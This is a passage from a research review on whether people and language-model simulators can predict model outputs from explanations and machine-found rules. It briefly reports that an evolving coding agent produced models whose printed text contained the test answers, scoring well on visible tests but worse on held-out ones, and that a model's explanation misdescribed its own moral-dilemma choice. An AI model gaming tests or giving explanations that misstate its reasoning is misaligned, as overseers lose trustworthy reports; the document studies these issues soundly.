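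Participants' comments suggest that explanations helped when they contained a criterion that also settled the new question. One explanation mentioned programs that provide free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students, and a participant used this to conclude that few students are guaranteed lunch. Another explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred from it that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of an explanation that was persuasive without settling the answer.

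Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favorable conclusion, but they used five language models as predictors, not people. They collected explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and tested them on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most of the cases were short profiles of patients, employees or bank customers. The altered case in each pair was a real profile from the same data that differed from the original in at most two features.

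Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on which model had written them. Because a high baseline leaves less room to improve, Mayne and colleagues also report the gain as a share of the largest gain possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, so the normalized gain was 0.0955 / 0.275, or about 35%. Across the 18 models, the normalized gain ranged from 11% to 37%. The same formula gives about 5% for Hong and Roth's human participants.

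The tasks also differed, so this gap does not show that language models use explanations better than people do. The same few features recur across profiles, whereas a new factual question may depend on something the explanation never mentioned. Hase and Bansal's income task also used profiles, and LIME's normalized gain was about 38% when people made the predictions. But Hong and Roth also had language models predict the answers of GPT-4 and two other models, and accuracy rose by about 15 points for a stronger predictor and 30 for a weaker one, so the kind of reader probably matters too.

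Without explanations, the predictors in Mayne and colleagues' experiment often expected an answer to change when it stayed the same. They made this mistake in 17% to 39% of such cases, and explanations reduced that to between 12% and 20%. Some of the overall improvement came from correcting this mistake, which people may make less often, since many of Hong and Roth's participants started by assuming that GPT-4 would give the same answer again. Mayne and colleagues' two strongest predictors also gained only about five points from explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for the others.

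The explanations were only partly specific to the models that wrote them. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the normalized gain for the GPT-5 family fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the drop was smaller for the other families. Much of the benefit therefore came from reasoning the models shared. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth similarly found that one model's step-by-step reasoning also helped a language model predict other models' answers.

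Explanations were least useful for dilemmas from the Moral Machine, the task in this group most like a study of human choice. The normalized gain there was only 6%, and explanations by several smaller models made predictions worse. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that the numbers were equal and that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. A reader who relied on the explanation would have predicted that it would go straight again. Across all the tasks, about 6% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

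### What separates the successes from the failures

Seeing the whole rule isn't enough to ensure that people can predict a model's output, and it isn't always necessary. The participants with eight visible weights could see the complete price model and still made the worst guesses. The heatmaps of huskies and wolves each explained just one output, but they kept highlighting the background, so people could work out the rule. If a choice model always picks the gamble with the higher minimum payoff, people could probably work that out from a few explanations that mention the minimum. But if the model is prospect theory, a reader could see many true explanations such as "a 50% chance counts for less than half" without learning when the choice switches.

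None of these experiments compared a whole rule with explanations of single outputs while keeping everything else the same. The evidence about the number of quantities is better, because the two-feature and eight-feature price models gave the same predictions for ordinary apartments. It fits with Slack and colleagues' finding that people simulated small decision trees more accurately than models that required more arithmetic. Lage and colleagues, however, found that extra complexity mostly slowed people down.

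It also seems to matter whether the same features appear in every case. LIME listed five features for both movie reviews and incomes, but it clearly helped only with incomes. This is probably because every person in the income data has an education and an occupation, so readers can reuse what they learn about those features, while the next movie review may contain none of the words in the last explanation. Gambles are more like the income data, since every gamble has payoffs and probabilities.

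Whether an explanation improves people's guesses about a model's output depends on why they guessed poorly without it. With the huskies and wolves, people were looking at the wrong part of the picture, and one correction fixed that. With the hotel reviews, people began near chance and stayed there, because knowing which words mattered did not let them work out the combined effect of all the words in a review. A choice model that ignored probabilities would be like the wolf classifier, since readers would need to learn only one surprising fact. Peterson and colleagues' mixture of theories is closer to the hotel-review models, because its weights change with every pair of gambles.

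## Teaching people a machine-found rule

A person who passes a simulation test can match a model's output. Michie's ultra-strong criterion is stricter because it also requires people to learn more from the rule than they would from the training examples alone.

*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reported the first trial of the criterion, which it reduced to a comparison of two average accuracies on new cases. The first is that of people who have briefly studied a set of examples. The second is that of people from the same population who have studied the program a machine learned from those examples. The machine passes if the second is higher.

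### A family relation disguised as chemistry

The trial used Metagol, an inductive logic programming system that learns logical rules from a few examples and some background facts. The 43 participants were cognitive science students who knew logic and Prolog, the programming language of the rules.

Participants imagined working in a laboratory with substances called aa, ab and so on. Twenty-one observations showed which substances turn into which others through two reactions, q1 and q2. Ten more results showed whether a pair of substances was "exothermic". From these, Metagol learned four rules, one for each possible sequence of two reactions. Under the combined rules, X and Y are exothermic if X turns into some third substance Z and Z turns into Y, through either reaction at each step.

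For example, ac turns into ag and ag turns into an, so the pair ac and an is exothermic. The pair ab and aq is not exothermic, because there are three steps between them. The concept is "grandparent", with q1 and q2 in place of "father" and "mother".

Twenty-two students first tried to work out the rule from the examples and answered seven questions about new pairs. They then saw Metagol's rules and answered seven similar questions. The other 21 students did an unrelated task, then saw the rules and answered the questions once.

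| Students | What they had studied | Average score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| First group, first test | Examples | 1.76 |
| First group, second test | Examples, then Metagol's rules | 5.24 |
| Second group | Metagol's rules | 4.33 |

Only one student in the first group stated the correct rules. Muggleton and colleagues left this student out of the averages, but including the student's perfect score would raise the first average only to 2.0.

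Finding the rule was hard because the student had to think of a third substance that the test result did not mention, look for it in the list, and notice that the order of the reactions did not matter. One student wrote down only the case of q2 followed by q1, which covers two of the five exothermic examples. A student who is given the rule only has to look for a chain of two links. Muggleton and colleagues conclude that some concepts are hard for people to learn from examples but easy to understand from an abstract explanation.

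Someone who guessed every answer would average 3.0, because five of the questions were true or false and two had four possible answers. The first group scored below that, probably because many of them chose "don't know", which was always an option. The students with rules scored between 1.3 and 2.2 points above guessing. The fairest comparison for Michie's criterion is between 1.76 and 4.33, since the 5.24 came from students taking the test a second time. That is still a large difference for groups of this size. But the participants could read Prolog, and the rule had no exceptions, which is rare for a rule about human choice.

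### Helper concepts without names

Machine-written programs often define a helper concept to avoid repetition. The rule for "great-grandparent" takes eight lines if it uses only "father" and "mother", but three if the program first defines a helper that covers both. A person would name this helper "parent", but in the program it has only the label p1.

In another experiment, Muggleton and colleagues gave 78 students programs for four family relations and asked seven questions about each. Every student saw some programs with the helper and some without. For some students, the programs used q1 and q2 instead of "father" and "mother".

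The helper did not make programs easier in general. It seemed to help with "great-grandparent", where it saved the most lines, but only among students who saw meaningless names and answered the questions before trying to name the relation. Even among them, the effect was not quite significant (p = 0.09). Students scored higher on average with "father" and "mother" than with q1 and q2 for all four relations, but the difference was clearly significant only for "grandfather".

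Students who recognized what a program meant scored much higher. Those who named the "grandfather" program correctly averaged 6.68 out of 7, while those who named it wrongly averaged 5.15. For "ancestor", the averages were 5.75 and 3.08. A reader who realizes that p1 means "parent" can answer from what they know about families. Anyone else has to go back to the definition of p1 each time it appears, which is three times in the "great-grandparent" program.

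Naming a program may also be a result of being able to work through it, since students who could already do so had a better chance of naming it. Asking students to think of a name first did not generally raise their scores. So the experiment gives only indirect evidence that unnamed helpers made the programs hard.

"Ancestor" was the hardest relation, although its program has only four lines. Its definition refers to itself, so a reader may have to apply it several times to answer one question. It also always came last, when students may have been tired.

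If a program about gambles contains a helper function that returns true when one option has the higher minimum payoff, a researcher could rename the function "has the better worst case" before giving readers the program. Lage and colleagues found that names slowed readers down when they had to look up the definitions, so a new name is likely to help only if readers already know the idea behind it.

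### When an explanation does harm

*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) builds on an earlier experiment in which machine-learned explanations helped people in some situations and harmed them in others. The task was a disguised version of noughts and crosses. The board had three islands with three territories each, and a player won by taking a whole island or three territories with the same resource.

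Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more with feedback, and then faced rotated or flipped versions of the first 15. During training, one group also received explanations in words and pictures, based on machine-learned rules. The main analysis covered 58 online participants with middling scores on the first test, 29 in each group.

In positions where the player could win in two moves, the group with explanations did better afterwards than the group without (p = 0.028). In positions with a win in one move, the explanations made no difference. Where winning took three moves, the performance of the group with explanations fell (p = 0.005).

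The researchers account for this with a "cognitive window", which sets two conditions for a benefit:

- **The rule must be small enough to learn.** If it is too complex, people pick up only part of it and may play worse than before.
- **Using the rule must take less mental work than solving the problem without it.** Otherwise there is nothing to gain.

The one-move rule fails the second condition, because applying it is no easier than looking for the winning territory. The three-move rule fails the first. To measure a rule's size, the researchers count how many programs of the same length a learner could in principle have to choose from:

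B = m^n × p^((1 + j)n)

Here n is the number of clauses (if-then statements) in the program, m is the number of templates for a clause, j is the largest number of conditions in a template, and p is the number of basic concepts. In the game, m was 4, j was 2 and p was 2, so each extra clause multiplies the count by 4 × 2³ = 32. Four clauses give about a million possible programs. The three-move rule has seven clauses when written out in full, which gives about 34 billion.

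People don't search through a billion programs mentally, so the count is best treated as a rough index of difficulty. The researchers estimated how many clauses people could handle from the strategies that participants in the same experiment wrote down, which partly explains why the limit fits the results. A stronger test would measure people's limit first and then predict which new rules will harm their performance. In trials with ordinary noughts and crosses, explanations had no consistent effect, perhaps because most adults already knew how to play.

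A rule about choice could be too obvious to be worth teaching or too complex to learn. People already expect a model to choose a gamble that is better in every outcome, so they gain nothing from being taught that it does. Agrawal and colleagues' moral model has 211 weights, which is probably too many for anyone to learn in a brief study.

Teaching the parts of a larger rule first can help people learn it. Ai and colleagues tested this with fruits of unknown weight, which people could compare two at a time on a balance. Some people learned to merge two piles already in order before learning to sort a jumbled pile, while others learned to sort first. Of 124 participants, the analysis included the 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were close to the average. Those who had learned merging first sorted significantly better (p = 0.001).

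Machine-learned explanations of merging had no significant effect on either merging or sorting scores. The researchers had expected this for merging, because the machine's rule took at least as much work as the obvious method. But each of the four groups had only about 20 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Advice about the order of teaching is better supported, so someone teaching prospect theory might let people practice with the value curve before adding the probability weights.

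### Explanations from a language model

In these experiments, researchers turned the machine's rules into readable explanations by hand. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tried to automate that step. A logic-learning system found a strategy for locating a fault in an electrical circuit, and language models translated its programs into plain English. Experts then chose among the highest-rated explanations and checked them for mistakes.

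The strategy is to pick the test that comes closest to halving the remaining possibilities. If any of eight gates could be faulty, a test that splits them four and four yields one bit of information, while a test that splits them one and seven yields only about 0.54 bits. The researchers scored people's choices by how much information the chosen test would yield, scaled so that the best available test counted as 1. After training on circuits, people also worked on two related problems, finding a blockage in water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list.

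Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 learned from examples and feedback alone, 62 also had the language models' explanations, and 42 had short explanations by experts. The groups did not differ significantly on circuits (p = .32), pipes (p = .85) or lists (p = .41). With groups of this size, the trial could easily have missed a benefit of less than about half a standard deviation.

The researchers then looked separately at the 56 people who had done well on their first test question. On circuits, those given expert explanations outscored those given none (p = .046), while the language models' explanations again made no difference. This result is tentative because it rests on fewer than 20 people per group on average and was one of several subgroup comparisons that the researchers had not planned in advance.

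If this finding holds up, the reason is probably length. The experts' explanations were brief and stuck to the main decision rule, while the language models' were longer and more elaborate. The finding would also mean that an explanation can suit one reader and not another. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that a machine that makes discoveries should adapt its teaching to what each reader already knows.

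### Flowcharts for planning

The strategies closest to a discovered rule about decisions come from research on planning. *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2020) used a game in which a monkey climbs a tree and collects the rewards along its path. The tree has 12 hidden rewards on three branches. Each branch passes through two rewards and then forks into two endpoints, each with its own reward. Players can uncover any reward for $1 before they choose a path, so they have to decide where to look and when to stop.

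The researchers used three versions of the game. In the first, rewards ranged from −$4 to $4 near the start and from −$48 to $48 at the endpoints. The second reversed these ranges, and in the third all rewards had the same range.

The route from computer to player had several steps:

1. An algorithm computed the strategy that earns the most after paying for information.
2. The researchers ran this strategy to produce 64 examples of its decisions.
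3. A program called AI-Interpret searched for a short logical rule that described the examples. If it could not describe them all, it dropped the groups of examples that fitted worst and tried again. It stopped when the rule earned close enough to what the original strategy earned.
4. The researchers picked the smallest of the resulting decision trees and translated it by hand into a flowchart with questions such as "Was the previously observed value a 48?"

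People with flowcharts planned better and made better decisions than people without them in three experiments, one for each version of the game. In a fourth experiment, the flowcharts improved decisions more than training did. The training told people how well they had done and corrected their mistakes, so this comparison is similar to Michie's.

However, the flowcharts were decision aids, so the experiments tested whether people could follow a strategy with help, which is easier than remembering it. People can also make better decisions without fully understanding the strategy. In the version with the large rewards at the endpoints, a player who remembers only "look at the endpoints first" avoids paying for the least useful information. To find out how much of the flowchart people could apply, a researcher would have to compare their clicks with the ones it prescribes.

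These flowcharts also differ in purpose from a choice model, since they tell people what they should do, whereas a choice model predicts what they will do. *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies* (2021), a later paper from the same group, examines strategies that people already use. Its method, Human-Interpret, returned 21 different strategies in 21 runs, each with a logical formula and a description in numbered steps. One of them, described as "Do not click," is to do no planning.

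In another strategy, the person searches for the best possible outcome, 48, one pair of endpoints at a time. They uncover one endpoint and, if it doesn't show 48, the other endpoint on the same branch. They repeat this with new pairs until they find a 48 or run out of endpoints.

A reader can simulate most of this description without a calculator. In the monkey's tree, if the first endpoint clicked shows 24, the next click must be on its sibling, and if the first endpoint shows 48, the clicking stops. But the description allows any of the six endpoints as the first click, so a fair test would accept all six.

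Strategies from different runs sometimes differed by a single term, such as "at depth 3" instead of "is an endpoint". These mean the same thing when every path has three steps, but on a tree with shorter branches, a reader who learned one version would wrongly predict the behavior of a person using the other.

### Chess concepts for grandmasters

The learners in the experiments described so far were students or online volunteers. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) instead worked with four top chess grandmasters. They extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a system that learned chess by playing against itself, and looked for ones that might go beyond what human players know. All four improved at solving positions the researchers had chosen as prototypes of these concepts.

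It is impressive that players at this level could still learn from a machine, but four people are too few to estimate how much other experts would benefit. The players could also have improved just from practicing with unusual positions. To show that the concepts themselves helped, a study would need a control group of grandmasters who practiced on equally difficult positions unrelated to the concepts and improved less.

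Prototype positions are also examples, so a player could learn from them without being able to put the concept into words, much as Kendall and Oprea's participants used rules they could not state. The equivalent for a neural choice model would be to show people gambles that clearly show one pattern, then test whether they can predict the model's choices on new gambles. This might work for patterns that nobody has managed to describe, but it would not produce a rule that one reader could pass on to another.

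## Using language models in place of human readers

Simulation tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers can usually test only a few explanations, but an automated search may produce hundreds of rules. Many researchers therefore use an *LLM simulator*, a large language model that takes the human reader's place. The model reads the rule or explanation and predicts the outputs, and researchers score its predictions as they would a person's.

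### Asking questions about a printed model

Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, used an LLM simulator to guide a search for new kinds of statistical model. They tried 716 models and put about 38,000 questions to the simulator. Each test has four steps:

1. Generate data from a known formula, such as y = 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus noise, with a third feature x₂ that has no effect.
2. Fit a model to the data.
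3. Print the fitted model as text. A linear model might print y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01.
4. Give a language model only this text and a question, and mark its answer right or wrong, allowing for small numerical errors.

One possible question is what the model predicts when x₀ is 2 and the other features are 0. The answer is 2.98 × 2 + 0.01 = 5.97. A harder question is which input produces a given output. For an output of 8.95, with the other features at 0, x₀ must be (8.95 − 0.01) / 2.98 = 3.

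There are 200 tests of six types:

| Type | Tests | What the language model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 32 | Identify which features matter and in which direction |
| Point simulation | 43 | Predict the output for a given input |
| Sensitivity analysis | 32 | Work out how the output changes when an input changes |
| Counterfactual reasoning | 28 | Find the input that gives a stated output |
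| Structural understanding | 28 | Answer questions about the whole model, such as where its output is highest |
| Complex function simulation | 37 | Predict outputs when the relationship has curves, steps or interactions |

Only 80 of the 200 tests, those for point simulation and complex function simulation, mainly measure forward simulation. The overall score combines them with questions that can be much easier. Across all the models in the main runs, the simulator correctly named the most important feature 97% of the time, but correctly simulated a sum of five features with mixed signs only 27% of the time. For some questions, the right answer is based on the formula behind the data instead of the fitted model, so a wrong answer can mean that the model fitted the data badly.

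A coding agent, which is a language model that writes and runs programs, repeatedly rewrote the code that fits and prints the predictive model to improve both the test score and the model's accuracy on 65 real and synthetic datasets. The agent saw its results on 43 of the tests, and Singh and colleagues kept the other 157 for the final evaluation. Some of the evolved models did well on the 43 tests because their printed text contained the answers, but they scored much lower on the other 157.

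GPT-4o answered 69% of those 157 tests correctly for ordinary linear regression and 17% for TabPFN, a large pretrained network that predicts very accurately. It answered 80% correctly for the best evolved model, TeacherStudentRuleSpline, and 71% for another, HingeEBM, which predicted nearly as well as TabPFN.

When the researchers repeated the 43 development tests with GPT-5.4 instead of GPT-4o, TabPFN's score fell to about zero. Scores were lower partly because GPT-5.4 often declined to answer when the text lacked the necessary information, while GPT-4o sometimes guessed and was occasionally right. The two simulators' scores still had a correlation of 0.83, so the models that were easier for one to simulate were mostly easier for the other.

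HingeEBM has a different problem, because its text leaves out part of the model. Singh and colleagues fitted it to data in which the effect of x₂ was 1.5 per unit above zero and only 0.3 per unit below. The model printed

y = 1.9688x₀ + 0.5194x₁ + 1.5351x₂ − 0.1190

This equation has only one slope for x₂, and a hidden second component captures the change in slope. If x₂ is −2 and the other features are 0, the printed equation gives about −3.19, while the formula behind the data gives −0.6. A reader could do the arithmetic correctly and still be far from the model's prediction. Eight of the ten evolved models that the researchers highlight have a display designed separately from the predictor. A researcher who prints a simplified version of a choice model therefore has to measure both how closely it matches the model and how well readers can apply it.

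The project aimed to make models readable by AI agents that analyze data. Giving the evolved models to four such agents improved the average quality of their analyses by 8% to 73%, as graded by GPT-4o against experts' work. But Singh and colleagues did not test the models with people. They write that it is unclear how well their tests measure readability for humans, and leave that question to future user studies.

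### High scores without an explanation

Poché and colleagues tested whether LLM simulators use the explanations they receive. Four language models predicted the outputs of text classifiers that identified, for example, whether a movie review was positive or which profession a biography described. The classifier had misclassified half of the test texts.

Some prompts included examples of the classifier's outputs, with or without explanations. The simplest prompt only described the task and listed the possible classes, so it contained no information about how the classifier behaved. Simulators given this prompt still scored above 0.7 on several datasets.

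To see why that is surprising, let c be the share of the classifier's correct outputs that the simulator matches, and e the share of its errors. Because the two kinds of case are equally common,

score = 0.5c + 0.5e

A simulator that always gives the true answer matches every correct output and no errors, so it scores 0.5. To score 0.7, it must also match at least 40% of the classifier's errors, because even when c is 1, e has to be (0.7 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.4. If c is 0.9, it must match half of the errors.

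A language model used as a simulator could predict a classifier's errors without knowing anything about the classifier if the same texts mislead both. For example, both might mistake a surgeon's biography for a physician's. Balancing correct outputs and errors, as Hase and Bansal did, therefore stops a simulator from scoring well just by knowing the true answers, but it could still score well by making the same mistakes as the classifier.

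Adding explanations changed little. The most helpful kind described the concepts the classifier associated with each class, and it generally raised scores by one to three percentage points for three of the four simulators. For the fourth, Llama 3.1, explanations mostly lowered scores. The content of the explanation also seemed to matter little. In a test where the classes were dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method linked dentists to terms such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another gave only academic terms that counted against that class. The average score was 0.712 with both methods.

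Simulators most clearly ignored the classifier on the IMDB movie reviews. With the simplest prompt, all four simulators gave the review's true sentiment more than 90% of the time but matched the classifier only about half the time. Telling a simulator to reproduce the classifier's output, even where its own answer would differ, generally lowered its scores.

Poché and colleagues conclude that simulators mostly solve the original task and that explanations change their answers only slightly. Explanations helped most clearly with emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where simulators did worse without them.

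Hiding the class names can prevent this shortcut. If the possible answers are "Class_0" and "Class_1", a simulator that recognizes a surgeon's biography can't determine the answer from that alone. But explanations can reveal the hidden names. To demonstrate this, the researchers added an explanation that linked each class only to its own name, so that Class_0 might come with the concept "surgeon". It contained no information about how the classifier works, yet it ranked first, scoring 2.2 points above the best real method and 13.8 points above no explanation. When the class names were visible, the same explanation made no significant difference.

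They make several recommendations for tests of this kind:

- Include extra cases that the model being explained gets wrong.
- Include an explanation that reveals the hidden labels and nothing else, to check whether the test rewards leaks.
- Use several simulators, preferably more capable ones, and report each one's results separately.
- Repeat the test enough times for a stable estimate, and report how large the differences are as well as whether they are significant.
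- Choose tasks that are new or difficult enough that a simulator can't solve them from what it already knows.

The simulators in this study had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. Larger models may make better use of explanations, although they may also have learned more about the original task.

### Comparing simulated readers with people

Researchers were comparing simulated readers with people before language models became common in this role. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), Chen, Johnson and colleagues trained a separate machine-learning model for each type of explanation. They trained each model on the inputs and explanations a person would see, along with the right answers, and then tested it on new cases.

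The researchers used two kinds of question about predictions. One was forward simulation, for which the human scores came from Hase and Bansal's experiment with income data. The other was whether the output would rise if one feature increased. For this, they recruited 80 people online, 20 for each type of explanation. The table gives the trained models' accuracy after 1,000 practice cases. SHAP, like LIME, assigns each feature a share of the credit for an output.

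| Task | Explanation | Trained model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| Forward simulation | Anchor | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| Forward simulation | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Effect of an increase | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| Effect of an increase | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| Effect of an increase | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |

LIME ranked first for both models and people, but the trained models scored 12 to 30 points higher than people. Small differences between explanations didn't carry over from models to people. SHAP slightly helped the trained model on the second task, but people given SHAP did slightly worse than people given no explanation, though not significantly. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using trained models to choose which explanations to test on people, and warn against treating the models' scores as estimates of human accuracy.

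Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, gave their simulated reader some human limits. The reader was a decision tree that could check at most two conditions in a row, and it received numbers rounded to one significant figure. One version could combine only the two most important features into a prediction, as a person in a hurry might.

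Experiments with this reader predicted 17 differences between types of explanation, for example that listing fewer features would help people under time pressure. Seven of these held among all 156 people in the analysis, and 13 held among the better-scoring half of each group. None of the differences went significantly in the opposite direction. The higher figure doesn't apply to readers in general, because that half was selected for doing well on the test. The groups were also small, with a median of ten people, so the study could have missed real differences.

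The simulated reader was least reliable for forward simulation, which required the most mental arithmetic. Under time pressure, none of the five predicted differences was significant among all participants. The pressure seems to have hurt people's performance more than the simulated reader's, even though the researchers had tried to build that limit into the simulation.

Neither study used a language model as the reader. Hong and Roth later used both people and language models as readers in experiments on models' explanations of their own answers.

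### One model explains and another predicts

*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses language models both to write explanations and to read them. The benchmark has ten simulated environments, each with a hidden model. A language model acting as a scientist runs ten experiments, then explains its findings in ordinary language within a length limit. GPT-4o, acting as a novice, receives the explanation without the data and predicts new results. The setup is similar to Arrieta and Nielsen's experiments with human describers and readers.

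One environment simulates a person who chooses between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. The hidden model is hyperbolic discounting. In its standard form, a reward of R dollars after a delay of D days has a present value of

V = R / (1 + kD)

where k measures impatience. If k is 0.05, $100 in 30 days is worth 100 / (1 + 0.05 × 30) = $40 now. Such a person will generally take $45 now over $100 in 30 days, but will turn down $35. An explanation such as "the participant is impatient" isn't enough to predict both choices. The novice needs the formula and k, or at least several examples of where the person switches.

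Gandhi and colleagues found that novices predicted less accurately than the scientists who had run the experiments. Explanations helped more in an environment about animal growth than in one about moral dilemmas.

When a novice predicts badly, comparing its predictions with the scientist's helps show why. If the scientist also predicts badly, it probably hasn't found the rule. This happened with hyperbolic discounting, where the scientist, GPT-4o, predicted worse as it ran more experiments. If only the novice predicts badly, the explanation may have left something out or the novice may have misapplied it.

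The researchers also varied how much the scientist knew about the setting. Some prompts explained that a participant was weighing delayed against immediate rewards, while others mentioned only a set of three values. After ten experiments, models often predicted better without the context. In some environments, they started from a strong assumption and kept it even when the results didn't fit.

### A complete text and a usable one

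A person needs a calculator for prospect theory's fractional powers, but a current language model can work through all ten steps or write a short program that does. A text is *complete* if it contains everything needed to apply the rule, and *humanly usable* if people can also apply it correctly with reasonable effort. If a language model predicts every test case correctly using only the text, the text must be complete, but this is only weak evidence that people could use it.

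Given the inputs, a computer can easily evaluate some equations that a person would struggle to work out by hand or even estimate. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) gives an example from an automated system used for comparison. The system's equation for the speed of a chemical reaction, which was inaccurate, began with the constant 1.49 × 10⁻⁶⁹ and raised the temperature to the power 25.804.

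Before recruiting people, researchers can still use simulators to check whether a rule is complete. The program that Wang and colleagues found for rock-paper-scissors has no parameter values in its code, and the priority heuristic doesn't fully specify how to round. If several simulators give different answers to the same case, or reply that information is missing, the researcher can look for a gap like these and fill it. The simulators should have a calculator or be able to run code, so that arithmetic mistakes don't look like missing instructions.

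A language model can also fill a gap from memory without the researcher noticing. Prospect theory is famous, so a simulator given its formulas without values for α and γ may use Tversky and Kahneman's estimates. The researcher can check for this by changing the values. With α = 0.95 and γ = 0.8, a 50% chance of $100 is worth about 38.4 and a sure $40 about 33.3, so the correct prediction is the gamble. A simulator that uses the published estimates will answer "$40". Another safeguard is to use unpublished rules. Rezaei and Krishnan (2026), in *From Residuals to Reasons*, used invented formulas to test whether language models could find structure in data that they could not have memorized.

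A language model's knowledge of how people choose is harder to rule out. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) cites studies in which language models came close to matching people's responses in economic games and moral judgments, though sometimes they predicted only the direction of an effect, not its size. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues against replacing participants in psychology experiments with language models. But even a model that can't replace participants can distort a simulatability test, because it can ignore the rule and guess what most people prefer, as a human reader can.

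Each simulator therefore needs its own baseline, measured without the explanation. The researcher should also choose diagnostic cases using the simulator's unaided guesses instead of people's. Hiding the names of the options won't help much, because the payoffs and probabilities already show which one is the gamble.

The researcher can also borrow Poché and colleagues' idea of an empty explanation. Some simulators would get only the sentence "This rule predicts what most people would choose" in place of the rule. If these simulators score as well as those given the full rule, the test is probably measuring what language models learned about people in training.

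Even a simulator that reliably uses the rule is a poor measure of how hard the rule is for a person to apply. It doesn't get bored or lose its place after 50 rounds, and its abilities change with each new version. A newer model may easily add up the five features that GPT-4o couldn't, but the sum will be no easier for a person. Making the text more fluent doesn't reliably help either. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, explanations that a language model had rewritten in smoother prose improved another model's predictions only slightly. Only a test with people can show whether smoother prose makes a rule about choices easier for them to apply.

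## Deciding what a pass or a failure shows

Suppose readers study prospect theory's formulas and then correctly identify the choice it predicts in 90% of diagnostic cases, compared with 50% for people who never saw the formulas. The readers can do something the others can't, but whether they understand prospect theory depends on what understanding is. Carl Hempel, a founder of the modern philosophy of scientific explanation, dismissed understanding as a subjective by-product of science. The case for a simulation test comes from later philosophers who treat understanding as an ability.

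### Understanding as an ability

According to *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (Ylikoski, 2009), a person who understands something knows how one thing depends on another, and can therefore work out what would have happened if things had been different and what will happen if someone changes them. In counterfactual simulation, people answer what-if questions of this kind.

Ylikoski writes that people can demonstrate understanding of a thing by controlling it, anticipating what it will do, or stating the principles that explain it. Forward simulation tests only anticipation, and Ylikoski warns against equating understanding with the ability to predict. People with tacit knowledge may predict well without being able to state what they know, as some of Kendall and Oprea's participants did, but science requires people to make their knowledge explicit.

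On this view, understanding also comes in degrees. A person understands a rule better the more circumstances they can predict its output in, and the more precisely they can do so. A reader who knows that a 50% chance of a prize is worth about 37% of the prize under prospect theory, but can't predict the value of a 10% chance, understands part of the theory. Researchers should therefore report which kinds of gamble readers could predict correctly, as well as their overall score.

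The philosopher Alison Hills gives a similar account of understanding why something is so. Someone who understands why the expected value rule picks a 50% chance of $100 over a sure $40 can explain that half of $100 is more than $40. They can also explain similar cases, such as why the rule picks a 25% chance of $200 over a sure $45. And if they learn only that one option has the higher expected value, they can conclude that the rule picks it. A simulation test checks whether readers can draw such conclusions, but the researcher has to ask for explanations separately.

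A feeling of understanding is a poor substitute for any of these abilities. Ylikoski describes experiments in which the psychologist Frank Keil and colleagues asked people to rate how well they understood various devices. They then explained in detail how the devices worked, answered questions that experts considered central, and read an expert's explanation. After each step, the participants rated their original knowledge again, and the ratings fell sharply. People were much better at judging how well they knew facts, procedures and stories. Readers of a rule may therefore judge fairly well whether they can carry it out, but overestimate how well they could explain it.

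Two of the causes Keil suggests could easily affect someone reading a rule. People may confuse what they can see with what they have in their heads, so a reader with the formula on the screen may feel they have learned it. People also rarely have to explain things, so they rarely discover that they can't.

Ylikoski suspects that scientists have the same problem, partly because journals give detailed instructions for presenting data and methods but none for presenting explanations. Keil's participants were not scientists, so this is still a hypothesis, but it is a good reason for researchers to test themselves on a rule before calling it understandable.

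### Recognizing consequences without calculating

A person can understand a theory without being able to calculate what it predicts. *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2003) calls a theory intelligible to scientists if they can recognize its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations. Whether a theory meets this criterion depends on the context and can change over time.

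Prospect theory has several consequences of this kind. Someone who knows that the theory gives small probabilities extra weight can predict that people will value a 5% chance of $100 more highly, relative to its expected value, than a 50% chance. Calculating with Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters confirms this. The 5% chance is worth about $10 for sure, twice its expected value, while the 50% chance is worth about $37, which is less than its expected value of $50.

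The reader can also tell that the theory's predicted choice will stay the same if every payoff becomes ten times larger. The value of an amount x is x^0.88, so multiplying any amount by ten multiplies its value by 10^0.88. Both options' values grow by the same factor, so the same option still has the higher value, and the reader can see this without calculating the factor.

Computing a rule's outputs is a different skill from understanding the rule. Someone with a calculator can find that prospect theory predicts a person will take a sure $38 over a 50% chance of $100, but will take the gamble over a sure $36. They might do this for hundreds of gambles without noticing that the theory predicts caution when the chance of winning is moderate and risk-taking when it is small. Someone else might know both tendencies but not whether the choice switches at $37 or at $45.

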